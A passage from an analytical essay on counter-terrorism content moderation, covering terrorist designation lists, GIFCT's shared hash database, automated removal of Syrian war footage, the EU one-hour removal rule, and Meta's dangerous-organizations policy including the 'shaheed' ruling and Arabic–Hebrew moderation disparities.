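These virtues are little evidence that the right names are on the list. Governments rarely designate themselves or their allies, so a list keyed to non-state groups leaves out most violence by states. The American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2019 was an exception, and it targeted an adversary. *Defining the Delta Between Hashed Terrorist Content and All Terrorist Content* (Raffish, 2021) examined the UN list, which technology companies used to decide what belonged in their shared database of terrorist videos. The list concentrated on parts of Africa and Asia and on Islamist groups. It omitted the Russian Imperial Movement, a white supremacist group that the US had already designated, and the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division. The Security Council does not have to sanction every group that might qualify,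 so absence from its list is weak evidence that a group is harmless, and unlisted groups make poor negative examples for a model.

Removal from a terrorist list can take years. The People's Mujahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, maintained that it had given up violence in 2001. A British tribunal called the refusal to lift its ban perverse in 2007, and the group came off the British list in 2008, the EU's in 2009 and the American one in 2012. Between the 2009 and 2012 removals, a bank in New York would have treated the group as a listed terrorist organisation, while a bank in London would not.

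Politics can also change a group's designation quickly. The Trump administration made Yemen's Houthi movement an FTO in January 2021. The Biden administration revoked the designation the next month, fearing that it would obstruct food imports, and listed the movement as an SDGT in 2024 after Houthi attacks on shipping. Trump restored the FTO designation in 2025. Some of these changes responded to events and were defensible, but the first reversal came within weeks because a new government viewed the consequences differently.

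Legal accountability also weakens as a listing spreads. Autistici/Inventati can petition OFAC or sue in the United States over the designation itself. But when its address stopped working, no authority had served an order that it could appeal.

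## The shared database of terrorist videos and the war footage removed by mistake

Platforms can't reliably identify execution videos by checking titles against the names on a sanctions list, because uploaders can title a video however they like. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), partly so that when one identified a terrorist video, the others could recognise copies. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the forum had 39 member platforms by the end of 2025, including TikTok, Discord and Anthropic. X, formerly Twitter, left during the year.

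### From one company's decision to another's match

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds an Islamic State recruitment film. The site decides that the film breaks its own rules and meets GIFCT's criteria for inclusion. Its software computes a hash and sends it to the shared database, with labels describing the content. The film and the uploader's details stay with the site. When someone later posts the film on a photo-sharing service, that service computes a hash, finds a match in the database and flags the post for a moderator. The service then applies its own rules, so it may delete the post, restrict it or leave it alone.

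GIFCT's description of the process includes a human check, but GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so how carefully anyone reviews a match depends on the company. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion about human rights and content moderation, warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review content flagged by the shared signals.

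The database holds two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (GIFCT, 2021) describes the main perceptual method, a Facebook program called PDQ. PDQ shrinks an image to a small grey square and breaks it down into patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It keeps 256 of the broader patterns and writes a one for each that is stronger than the median and a zero for the rest.

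A photograph and a copy with a watermark will have nearly the same 256 digits. Two unrelated pictures will differ by chance in about 128 places. Facebook suggests treating two pictures as a match if they differ in about 30 places or fewer. A higher limit would catch more of the heavily edited copies, but also more pictures that merely look similar. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* recommends combining the two kinds of hash to balance precision against recall, the share of wanted files that a system finds.

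Much of the work is catching edited copies. After a gunman streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in a day and found more than 800 visually distinct versions. At the end of 2025, the database held 90,772 hashes from that attack.

A match shows only that a new file looks like an old one. Whoever labelled the old file judged it to be terrorist material, and every later match repeats that judgement, right or wrong. A classifier scores unlabelled videos by how closely they resemble examples in its training data. It can catch a propaganda film the day it is released, but it can also wrongly flag a film that no one has ever considered terrorist.

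Neither method can determine why someone posted a video. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists* acknowledges that activists, academics and news outlets may share terrorist content to raise awareness or analyse it. Companies also use hashes to find images of child sexual abuse, where the poster's purpose rarely matters. Tech Against Terrorism's *understanding hash list sizes* notes that whether a post of terrorist material breaks a rule or a law often depends on context, and that terrorist hash databases are comparatively small.

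### The inclusion rules

The founding companies had different definitions of terrorism and chose the UN sanctions list as a common baseline. A file qualified if a member had removed it as terrorist content and a listed group had produced it. In practice, nearly all the files came from al-Qaida, the Taliban, Islamic State and other groups the UN had listed.

GIFCT has since described this starting list in two ways. Its 2022 rules refer to the UN's Consolidated Sanctions List, which includes the Taliban. Its reports for 2024 and 2025 refer to the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, which has not covered the Taliban since 2011, when the Security Council gave them a separate list. A Taliban video qualifies under the first description but would have to qualify on other grounds under the second.

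The Christchurch gunman was not on a UN list, so his video did not qualify. GIFCT responded by admitting content that an attacker or accomplice produces during an attack, but only once it has activated its emergency procedure. It still excludes bystander footage. The gunman's manifesto stayed out for two more years because the database accepted only images and videos. The man who shot and killed 23 people in El Paso that August had cited the manifesto as an inspiration.

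After the 2021 review, GIFCT added attackers' manifestos, branded publications such as a group's magazine, and hashes of web addresses that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets four conditions for material that enters the database through this behavioural route. A non-governmental body must have produced the material, and it must carry a recognisable sign of affiliation, such as a logo or slogan. The group or movement behind it must be centred on hatred of people based on a characteristic such as race, religion or sex. The material must also call for violence in support of that hatred.

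These conditions amount to an unusual definition of terrorism. Security Council Resolution 1566 requires an aim such as intimidating a population or coercing a government, but it doesn't require hatred. GIFCT's conditions cover a neo-Nazi magazine that calls for attacks on mosques, but not a pamphlet that calls for the murder of bankers and government ministers, because neither group is a protected category. The pamphlet is excluded even though GIFCT has had an ideology label for far-left violence. A drug cartel's recruitment video is also excluded unless the cartel preaches hatred.

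Naureen Chowdhury Fink, GIFCT's executive director, was more optimistic in a 2026 interview with CTC, the counter-terrorism centre at the West Point military academy. Asked how members were coping with at least 25 new American terrorist designations in a year, Fink replied that the database could adapt because its criteria are based on behaviour and do not limit content by perpetrator. That is true of attack footage, which can qualify whoever the attacker is, but the published rules for propaganda are much narrower than Fink implied.

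### What the database contains

| | July 2021 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items | 320,000 | 408,000 |
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 77% | 70% |
| Graphic violence | 14% | 15% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 2% | 6% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.1% | 2% |
| Content from specific attacks | 7% | 13% |

The 2025 percentages are shares of all 2.4 million hashes, recalculated from GIFCT's figures. They overlap slightly because some hashes have more than one label. One item can have many hashes because each edited version adds another.

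Glorification, the largest category, is also among the most open to interpretation. GIFCT defines it as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". Two moderators could easily disagree about whether a song in honour of a dead fighter condones his last attack. When the material had to come from a UN-listed group, moderators could resolve many such doubts by identifying who produced it.

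Critics had complained for years that relying on the UN list produced a database of Islamist material. In 2021 GNET, GIFCT's research arm, published an argument that the list could bias the database even if the list was fair, since the UN does not sanction every terrorist group. GIFCT accepted that the focus was lopsided and presents its wider rules partly as a remedy.

The remedy has had little visible effect on the database's contents. Far-right attackers' own footage of the Christchurch shooting and the attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, made up 6.6 per cent of the database in 2021. By the end of 2025 the share was about 7 per cent, including footage of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo. Most of the growth in attack footage came from the 2022 murder of a Hindu tailor in Udaipur, India, by two Muslim men who filmed it. Hashes from that murder make up 5 per cent of the database.

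The pattern is similar for documents. GIFCT counted about 200 distinct texts in both 2022 and 2025, although manifestos and magazines were supposed to be the main way for white supremacist material to enter the database. Some of their pages may be among the images instead.

GIFCT's published figures on ideology are incomplete. GIFCT (2022) reported that 96.56 per cent of hashes with an ideology label were Islamist, but only about 1,000 of 2.1 million hashes had such a label. A year later, members had labelled 7 per cent, but the report listed the available ideologies without giving each one's share (GIFCT, 2024). The hash-sharing chapters for 2024 and 2025 have no ideology figures. Some imbalance is expected because Islamic State's media offices produced videos in bulk, while a lone gunman may leave one recording and one manifesto. But the published figures do not show how much of the imbalance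 reflects what terrorists produce and how much reflects the old rule.

### The START review and delisted groups

In 2024 GIFCT asked for an outside review of its criteria. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October to look for gaps and suggest additions. Researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led the sessions with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. They recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT (2025) promised to implement the recommendations that year.

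It is unclear what effect the START recommendations had. In the hash-sharing chapter of its report for 2025, GIFCT did not identify any as adopted, and it still linked to the inclusion rules from December 2022. The working group had examined why so few members comment on one another's hashes. About 2 per cent of hashes had comments both before the review and a year after it. GIFCT plans another group for 2026 to discuss audio, the sharing of web addresses and other possible refinements.

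The 2022 rules have no provision for a group that leaves the UN list. GIFCT gives four reasons why a member might withdraw a hash: a periodic check of its own submissions, a comment from another member, a change in how extremists use the material, or the loss of the original file. A periodic check might reveal a delisting. Otherwise, the general policy is to keep hashes in the database so that members can recognise the same file if it is uploaded again.

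There is a good case for keeping many of these hashes. A beheading video is still unacceptable after the group that made it has disbanded or joined a government, though a speech by the group's leader might become acceptable if diplomats now meet with him. Somebody would have to watch the original files again to tell the two kinds apart, but GIFCT has never had those files. The company that submitted a hash may have deleted its copy years ago, when its retention period ended.

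### Mistakes inside the database

The same gap makes errors hard to find. In 2022 GIFCT asked several members to check random samples of their own hashes. The members reported no significant quality errors and removed a very small number of hashes that did not belong. GIFCT gave no sample size or error rate, and the companies were reviewing their own work.

Comments from other members are a more independent test. By late 2022, members had commented on 34,014 hashes submitted by other companies and judged that 6 per cent, or about 2,000, did not meet the criteria. GIFCT warned against applying that rate to the whole database, because members comment on whichever hashes they happen to match. It also attributed many of the objections to differences between companies' policies.

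By the end of 2023, about 45,000 hashes had comments, and the disputed share had fallen below 0.01 per cent, or fewer than five hashes. Removals may explain part of the fall, since objections to a hash disappear when it is withdrawn. The few remaining disputes were mostly about whether the producer was a terrorist or violent extremist organisation, which better matching software cannot settle.

One confirmed mistake was a music video that was neither violent nor explicit. Another company noticed the match and commented on two hashes, and the company that had submitted them reviewed and withdrew them. The correction worked as intended, but it depended on a second company objecting. About 98 per cent of hashes have no recorded opinion from a second company.

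### YouTube's classifier and the Syrian war

The best-known losses of legitimate footage began in the summer of 2017, when YouTube, under pressure from governments and advertisers, expanded its use of machine learning to find extremist videos. YouTube announced on 1 August that the software had more than doubled its removals and, over the previous month, had taken down three quarters of the videos removed for violent extremism before any user complained. Between June and December, staff reviewed nearly two million videos, partly to supply labels for the software, and removed more than 150,000, according to YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki.

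Videos from Syria soon began to disappear, along with whole channels. Since 2011 Syrians had used YouTube as an archive of the war, because few foreign reporters could enter the country safely. Much of their footage shows things a model would learn to associate with Islamic State propaganda, such as explosions, corpses, armed men and the flags of rebel groups. A film celebrating a bombing can look almost identical to one documenting it. The journalist Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, and Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, also lost videos or had them restricted.

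The Syrian Archive, now part of the Berlin organisation Mnemonic, had been copying such videos since 2014 and could check which ones were still online. In *Caught in the Net* (2019), written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the video advocacy group Witness, it counted at least 206,077 videos that had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019. Of these, 381 documented attacks on hospitals and other medical facilities.

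Human Rights Watch reported in *Video Unavailable* (2020) that 21 per cent of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's catalogue, roughly 367,000, were no longer available by June of that year. It also checked 5,396 social media posts and videos that its own publications had cited as evidence of abuses, most of them cited in the previous five years, and found that 619, about 11 per cent, were no longer available.

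These counts include some videos that went missing for other reasons. Uploaders delete their own work, sometimes out of fear, and platforms also remove videos for gore or copyright, so the classifier's error rate can't be calculated from the counts. Still, a large body of evidence became unavailable on the platform that had held it, and the sudden closures in 2017 make it very likely that automated enforcement caused a good part of the loss.

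Prosecutors use war footage as evidence. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court relied heavily on seven videos of killings when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. A platform following its rules on graphic violence and terrorism would have good reason to remove all seven.

YouTube replied that it sometimes makes mistakes because it has so many videos, and that it restores videos and channels when it learns of a mistake. It did restore many. It also advised people to add context, since its rules allow violent footage with a documentary or educational purpose. This advice is reasonable for a newsroom, but a man filming an air strike from his roof may have no time to write a caption, and he may be dead or displaced by the time the removal notice arrives.

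### The Home Office's Islamic State detector

In February 2018 the British Home Office announced a classifier for Islamic State propaganda and published its error rates, which is rare in this field. It had paid a London company, ASI Data Science, £600,000 to build the software, which the company trained on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. The Home Office reported that the classifier detected 94 per cent of the propaganda with 99.995 per cent accuracy, and that out of a million randomly selected videos only 50 would need human review.

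The software looked only for Islamic State's videos, so nobody had to decide what terrorism is. The group also had a consistent house style, which helps a model. But the Home Office did not release the test videos, and the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. The figure of 50 in a million most naturally means a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent.

On a platform that receives five million videos a day, that rate would produce about 250 false positives a day, or 91,000 a year. The classifier's precision would depend on how many of the five million videos are propaganda.

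| Islamic State videos among 5 million uploads | Caught | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1 in 10,000) | 470 | 250 | 65% |
| 50 (1 in 100,000) | 47 | 250 | 16% |
| 5 (1 in a million) | about 5 | 250 | 2% |

If about one upload in 19,000 came from Islamic State, half of the flagged videos would be genuine propaganda. At a lower rate, most would be innocent. A large company could still afford to have people review 300 videos a day, so the software could be very useful for choosing what moderators see, but it would be a poor basis for automatic deletion.

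The Home Office was thinking mainly of small sites that could not build their own tools. A site with 10,000 uploads a day would get one false positive every two days, few enough for a single moderator to handle. But if the site had almost no propaganda, nearly everything the software flagged would be innocent, and the moderator might stop checking carefully.

The overall false positive rate also doesn't show whose videos are wrongly flagged. Suppose that one video in 1,000 on the large platform is news or amateur footage from a war zone, which makes 5,000 a day. If all 250 false positives are among them, the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the war footage and nothing else, but the overall rate is still 0.005 per cent. A test on randomly selected videos would barely show the problem, because so few of them would be war footage. To find it, the developers would have to test the software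 on several thousand videos of the kind the Syrian Archive collects.

### The European Union's one-hour rule

In 2020, France passed a law that gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content when the authorities ordered it. The Constitutional Council struck down the one-hour rule, partly because officials alone decided what was unlawful and platforms had no time to get a judge's ruling before they had to comply. The EU adopted its own one-hour rule in 2021, in Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022.

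The regulation takes its definition of terrorism from a 2017 EU directive, which lists serious crimes, including some attacks on property, that count as terrorist if the aim is to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation, or seriously destabilise or destroy a country's basic structures. Content is terrorist if it incites such a crime, recruits for one or for a terrorist group, threatens to commit one, or teaches people to make weapons for one. Glorifying past attacks counts as incitement only if it advocates terrorist offences and creates a danger that someone will commit one. This test is stricter than GIFCT's glorification label, which has no danger requirement.

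An authority in any member state can order a hosting company to remove such content throughout the EU within an hour of receiving the order. If the authority has never sent that company an order before, it should normally explain the procedure 12 hours in advance. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A company that receives repeated orders may also have to take further measures against terrorist content, but an authority cannot force it to use automated tools. The European Commission's first draft, in 2018, would have let authorities require such tools.

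Material published for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism is exempt, and so are controversial views expressed in public debate. The authority must assess the true purpose of the publication. Hash matching cannot apply this test, because the same clip can be illegal on a supporter's channel and lawful in a news bulletin. A moderator can look at the surrounding channel, the commentary and the account's history, but an hour is little time to do that in an unfamiliar language. A company also has an obvious reason to delete first when it weighs a fine against a complaint from one Syrian uploader.

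Governments have issued few formal orders. In its implementation report of February 2024, the Commission counted at least 349 by the end of 2023. Germany issued 249 of them, Spain 62 and France 26, and the rest came from Austria, Romania and the Czech Republic. The Commission concluded that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content, but its count measures only how often governments used the power, not how often they used it correctly. The regulation also required a fuller evaluation by June 2024.

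In half of 2017, YouTube removed more than 400 times as many videos for violent extremism as European governments ordered removed from all platforms in the regulation's first 19 months. Police referrals, which ask a company to check a post against its own rules, also far outnumber the orders. Companies therefore make most removals under their own terms of service, where the exemption for journalism does not directly apply. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly makes up for this by requiring platforms to explain removals and let users appeal.

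### Counting what is gone

A terrorist video that a platform misses stays online, where a reporter, a rival company or a minister's adviser can find it and complain. Anyone can search for Islamic State films, search again a few days later and publish the number still there. But only the platform can see a video it has wrongly removed, and if the software blocks the video during upload, the public never sees it.

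Appeal counts are an incomplete substitute because they leave out everyone who doesn't appeal. The Global Network Initiative's summary notes that affected users may get no explanation and have no way to object, and that wrongful enforcement is more likely to affect Muslims, speakers of minority languages and other groups already under surveillance. A low number of appeals may mean few mistakes, or it may mean that the uploaders have fled, lost their passwords or given up. Outside researchers can count only the material they had catalogued before it disappeared, and they have to guess why it disappeared.

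A platform could measure its mistaken removals much better by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of all removals, including those nobody contested. The Digital Services Act goes a little way toward this by requiring platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But platforms still apply their own rules to decide what counts as an error, so a company that bans all footage of a listed group could delete a war crimes archive and report no mistakes.

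GIFCT publishes even less about the effects of its database. After an early online training session on hashing, the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* complained that the forum had disclosed little about how companies used the database. The Counter Extremism Project wants more removals, but it lacked the same information as those who fear too many. A human rights assessment in 2021 recommended that GIFCT develop measures of the database's use, and in 2022 the forum listed the idea for further consideration. The hash-sharing chapters of its later reports give counts of what is in the database, but not how many posts matched or what members did about them. Fink answered the general charge of secrecy by pointing to the annual reports and regular consultation with outside groups.

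One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that refusing to share hashes would probably carry greater human rights risks than sharing them, especially where the aim is to protect children or prevent violence. The Christchurch video strongly supports that view, since few people would want each platform to find every copy by itself. The argument is weaker for a classifier that deletes new war footage, because the first copy may be the only one.

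Preserving what platforms remove would limit the damage. The EU regulation requires companies to keep content removed under it for six months, for appeals and terrorism investigations. War crimes cases are not among the listed purposes, and they often begin years after the events. Human Rights Watch has called for an independent archive where platforms would deposit removed material for investigators, though privacy law makes companies wary of keeping it. The 2021 assessment urged GIFCT to promote legal exceptions for evidence, and a year later GIFCT described those discussions as ongoing. The shared database cannot serve as an archive because a hash cannot be converted back into a video.

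## Meta's list of dangerous organizations

Hash matching can find copies of a known video, but most posts about armed groups are new material, such as comments, headlines and photographs of funerals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, judges these posts under its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals. The policy depends on an unpublished list of names that Meta compiles partly from American designation lists. Unlike a bank's sanctions filter, which restricts what listed people can do with their money, Meta's list also restricts what billions of other people can say about them.

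### Tiers, bans and exceptions

The public text of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy divides the list into two tiers. Tier 1 covers terrorist, hate and criminal organizations, including every person or group the US government has designated a foreign terrorist organization, a global terrorist or a drug kingpin. Tier 2 covers armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians, and certain militias and hateful groups that Meta considers less dangerous.

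Meta defines a terrorist organization as a non-state actor that carries out, advocates or substantially supports planned violence against civilians or others taking no direct part in hostilities. The group must also intend to coerce or influence a population, government or international organization for a political, religious or ideological aim. Property damage counts only if it is linked to death or serious harm. Guerrillas who attack only an army belong in Tier 2, which puts Meta closer to Ben Saul's model definition than to the British statute. But if the State Department designates those guerrillas, Meta puts them in Tier 1 anyway, so its own definition can add groups to those the US designates but cannot exclude any of them.

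| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts run by or for the group | Banned | Banned |
| Glorifying its violence or hatred | Banned | Banned |
| Giving it money, goods or recruits | Banned | Banned |
| Passing on its statements without comment | Banned | Not banned |
| Mentioning it without a clear purpose | Meta may remove | Not banned |

Meta defines glorification as defending a group's violence as justified, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join the group. One of its examples is a post claiming that Hizbul Mujahideen, a militant group in Kashmir, is winning its war for independence. A military analyst could write nearly the same sentence when forecasting the outcome of the war.

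Users may report on listed groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. They may also discuss the human rights of listed people, and Meta allows some satire. But users have to make their purpose clear, and Meta removes posts that leave it in doubt. This is the reverse of the rule in the law of war, where doubt about a person's status counts in that person's favour, although the stakes for Meta's users are much lower.

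Moderators have often missed the exceptions. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) describes several removals that the Board reversed. In one removed post, an Urdu-language newspaper wrote about a Taliban announcement on girls' education. Another wrongly attributed a quotation to Joseph Goebbels in an argument about American politics, and a third shared an Al Jazeera report of a threat by a listed group. Meta had left up three posts containing the slogan "From the River to the Sea", and in 2024 the Board agreed that they did not break this policy.

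Until the end of 2023, Meta banned "praise" of Tier 1 names, which could mean saying anything positive about them. The Intercept reported that Meta had admitted internally that the policy censored more speech than it intended. In August 2023 Meta allowed more social and political discussion, and in December it replaced the ban on praise with bans on glorification and "unclear references". It also reduced the number of tiers from three to two. A critic quoted by The Intercept (2023) thought "glorification" was hardly less vague than "praise". The change may be even smaller than that suggests, because Meta counts positive remarks that don't glorify violence as unclear references and can still remove much of what the old rule covered.

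By October 2026 Meta had also narrowed its militia category. The category used to cover armed groups that were organized like unofficial security forces and, for example, prepared for civil war or urged violence against officials. A group now qualifies only if it aims to take over or disrupt police, military or immigration enforcement through violence, has taken a substantial step toward that aim on Meta's own platforms, and has made several threats or calls for serious violence. Some groups may therefore have left the militia category without changing their behaviour. Meta has also dropped a separate category for conspiracy networks linked to physical harm.

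### The leaked list

In October 2021 The Intercept published a full copy of the list. It had more than 4,000 entries, including terrorists, drug cartels, rebel armies, musical acts and long-dead historical figures. Meta attributed nearly 1,000 of the entries to the American list of global terrorists. Most of the people and groups in Tier 1 were Muslim, Arab or South Asian, while mostly white American militias were concentrated in Tier 3, the most lenient of Meta's three tiers at the time.

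Meta inherited part of this imbalance from the American lists, which concentrate on foreign and especially Islamist groups. Meta itself decided which tier to put the militias in. Treating a militia that has killed nobody more leniently than Islamic State is defensible, but many of the Tier 1 names were individuals or minor organizations, and users had no way of knowing that the strictest rules applied to speech about them.

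Meta adds entities to its list much more often than it removes them. It told the Oversight Board that it had designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, most of them criminal or terrorist, and had used its removal process fewer than ten times. The revised process in Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024) allows removal only if a group has given up violence and hate, no longer serves as a symbol of them, and is not on any of the three American lists.

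The last condition ties the list to American foreign policy. When Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was advancing on Damascus in late 2024, Meta removed two posts of speeches by the group's commanders. In one, a commander told fighters to save their bullets for the enemy because Damascus awaited them. In the other, posted by a self-described journalist, a commander told Assad's soldiers to defect, flee or die. The speeches called for violence, but they were also news for Syrians who wanted to know what the advancing army intended. Even after the group's leaders had become the government, Meta's own rule prevented it from delisting the group until the United States did. The policy's wording now also covers Palestine Action everywhere, regardless of what happens to the British ban.

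Meta cites its legal obligations, but it is unclear how much of this policy US law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) argues that, as far as is publicly known, US law does not forbid listed groups from using free social media. Even if it did, that would be a much stronger reason to close the groups' accounts than to delete praise from people unconnected to them.

Meta says it keeps the list secret because publication could help banned groups get around its rules and could endanger employees. It has also cited lawsuits by groups that discovered they were listed, including the Italian far-right movement CasaPound. The risk to employees is credible when the listed group is a cartel. The argument about evasion is weak for groups the US government has already publicly named, but stronger for small groups that may not know Meta is watching them. The lawsuits are as much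 a reason to publish the list as to keep it secret, because a group that doesn't know it is listed cannot challenge the decision.

The Board asked Meta to publish at least the number of names in each tier and how many it adds and removes each year. Meta refused in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) because it said people might misinterpret totals without the full list, but it agreed to explain its procedures and audit old entries. SMEX, a digital rights group, called the reply vague and inadequate.

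### "Shaheed"

Arabic speakers use "shaheed" for someone who dies for a cause, in a war, in an accident or as a victim of violence. It is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosques. The usual English translation is "martyr", which suggests approval more strongly than "shaheed" does.

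Meta translated the word that way and presumed that anyone who applied it to a listed person was praising that person. It did not ban the word on its own or when applied to other people, but its exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation did not cover posts that applied the word to a listed person. The Oversight Board's examples of posts that Meta would remove included a government's press release confirming a death and a resident's complaint about potholes in a street named after a listed man. Each removal also brought a severe strike, a penalty that can quickly lead to an account being suspended.

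According to Meta, "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It is an everyday honorific for the dead, and the list covered thousands of people and organizations, along with the organizations' unnamed members. Where listed groups govern or fight, news about them often reports deaths. Meta's blanket rule treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list. The Oversight Board believed that the rule also discouraged moderators from looking at context, which led them to wrongly remove posts about people who were not on the list. Meta trains its classifiers on moderators' decisions, so the presumption that the word was praise would have passed into the training labels.

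Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Board to choose among three options:

- keep the ban
- allow the word if the post fell under one of the exceptions and contained no other praise and no signal of violence
- allow the word unless the post contained other praise or a signal of violence

Under the second option, a moderator or a program must first establish that a post is, for example, journalism or neutral discussion, which depends heavily on context. Under the third, they only have to look for other violations and signals of violence. Software can recognise a rifle in a photograph much more easily than it can tell that a post has a neutral purpose.

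In March 2024 the Board recommended a version of the third option. It accepted only three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, and a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. It rejected references to military language and to destroyed property as too broad. It also wanted the exceptions to apply even when a signal was present, because a newspaper reporting a commander's death often prints a picture of the commander holding a gun.

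A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members pointed out that terrorist organizations use the word to glorify killers, which can attract recruits, and thought this danger justified the ban. Others wanted caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the mistaken removals. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024), a statement from a group that monitors online antisemitism, warned that a looser rule would let through more material supporting terrorism. The majority replied that Meta could still remove glorification, support and incitement under its other rules. That seems right to me as a matter of design, but it assumes that Meta enforces those rules well, which CyberWell doubted.

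After the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or group. But the researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta had been removing posts that applied the word to listed people. The study therefore shows that the word is usually used innocently, but it provides little evidence about the posts in dispute.

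Meta tested the advice on real posts from countries where people use the word often. It concluded that the Board's three signals caught the most harmful posts without restricting too much speech, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt the recommendation in full. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports the Board's estimate that daily posts containing the word and with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent after the change. Some of the rise may reflect events in the news, and the estimate does not measure how many of the additional posts were harmless. Meta had also promised to add examples of unclear references to the public policy, including one with "shaheed", but the word does not appear in the October 2026 text.

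### Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021 Israeli plans to evict Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests, and then to Hamas rocket fire and Israeli air strikes. Palestinians complained that Meta was deleting their posts about the events. The Oversight Board called for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy. BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined individual removals, and compared internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine.

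BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed posts and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more posts in Arabic, relative to the number of users. Its software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. BSR attributed this largely to the policy's link to American terrorist lists and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta appeared to miss more violations in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff just before the crisis. BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. It found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias.

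The study had no independently checked sample for calculating error rates. Nobody knew how many posts from Israel or Palestine broke the rules, so a higher rate of flagging in Arabic could reflect more violations, closer scrutiny or both. The finding about wrongful removals is stronger evidence because it concerns posts that did not break the rules. But BSR considered the underlying data too unreliable to publish, so outsiders can't check the size of the difference.

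One likely cause was the workload, as the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days. Another was that Meta did not always send posts to moderators who understood the dialect. According to the study, as quoted by The Intercept (2022), the Arabic classifiers were also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because their training data reproduced the mistakes of moderators who lacked the language skills. Hiring better moderators would not correct such a model unless Meta also relabelled the old examples.

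Another mistake came from a sanctions list. A contractor's employee was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. Instagram users could not find the hashtag in searches, although many were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had just entered. Meta has since required its own specialists to approve new blocked terms.

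In September 2022 Meta said it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. Meta (2023) said it would also add software to recognise Arabic dialects, and in November 2024 it began sending posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The company has given up on measuring how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, and has stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties. It has still not published how many posts it removes under its own rules at governments' request. According to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch, Israel's state attorney sent platforms 9,500 such requests in the five weeks after the attack of 7 October, nearly 60 per cent of them to Meta, and the platforms complied with 94 per cent.

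Meta had a Hebrew classifier, but some of its tools lacked enough Hebrew data to be effective, according to Schechner and colleagues' *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report. Internal documents described in The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) indicate that Meta had a system for measuring how well it moderated Arabic but had none for Hebrew. Without one, Meta could not tell whether the gap BSR found had closed.

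### Lowering the threshold in October 2023

After the attack of 7 October, hateful comments surged on Instagram. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's report, Meta's software had acted on comments it rated at least 80 per cent likely to be hostile. Meta lowered this threshold to 40 per cent for the region, then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories when too many hostile comments still came from there.

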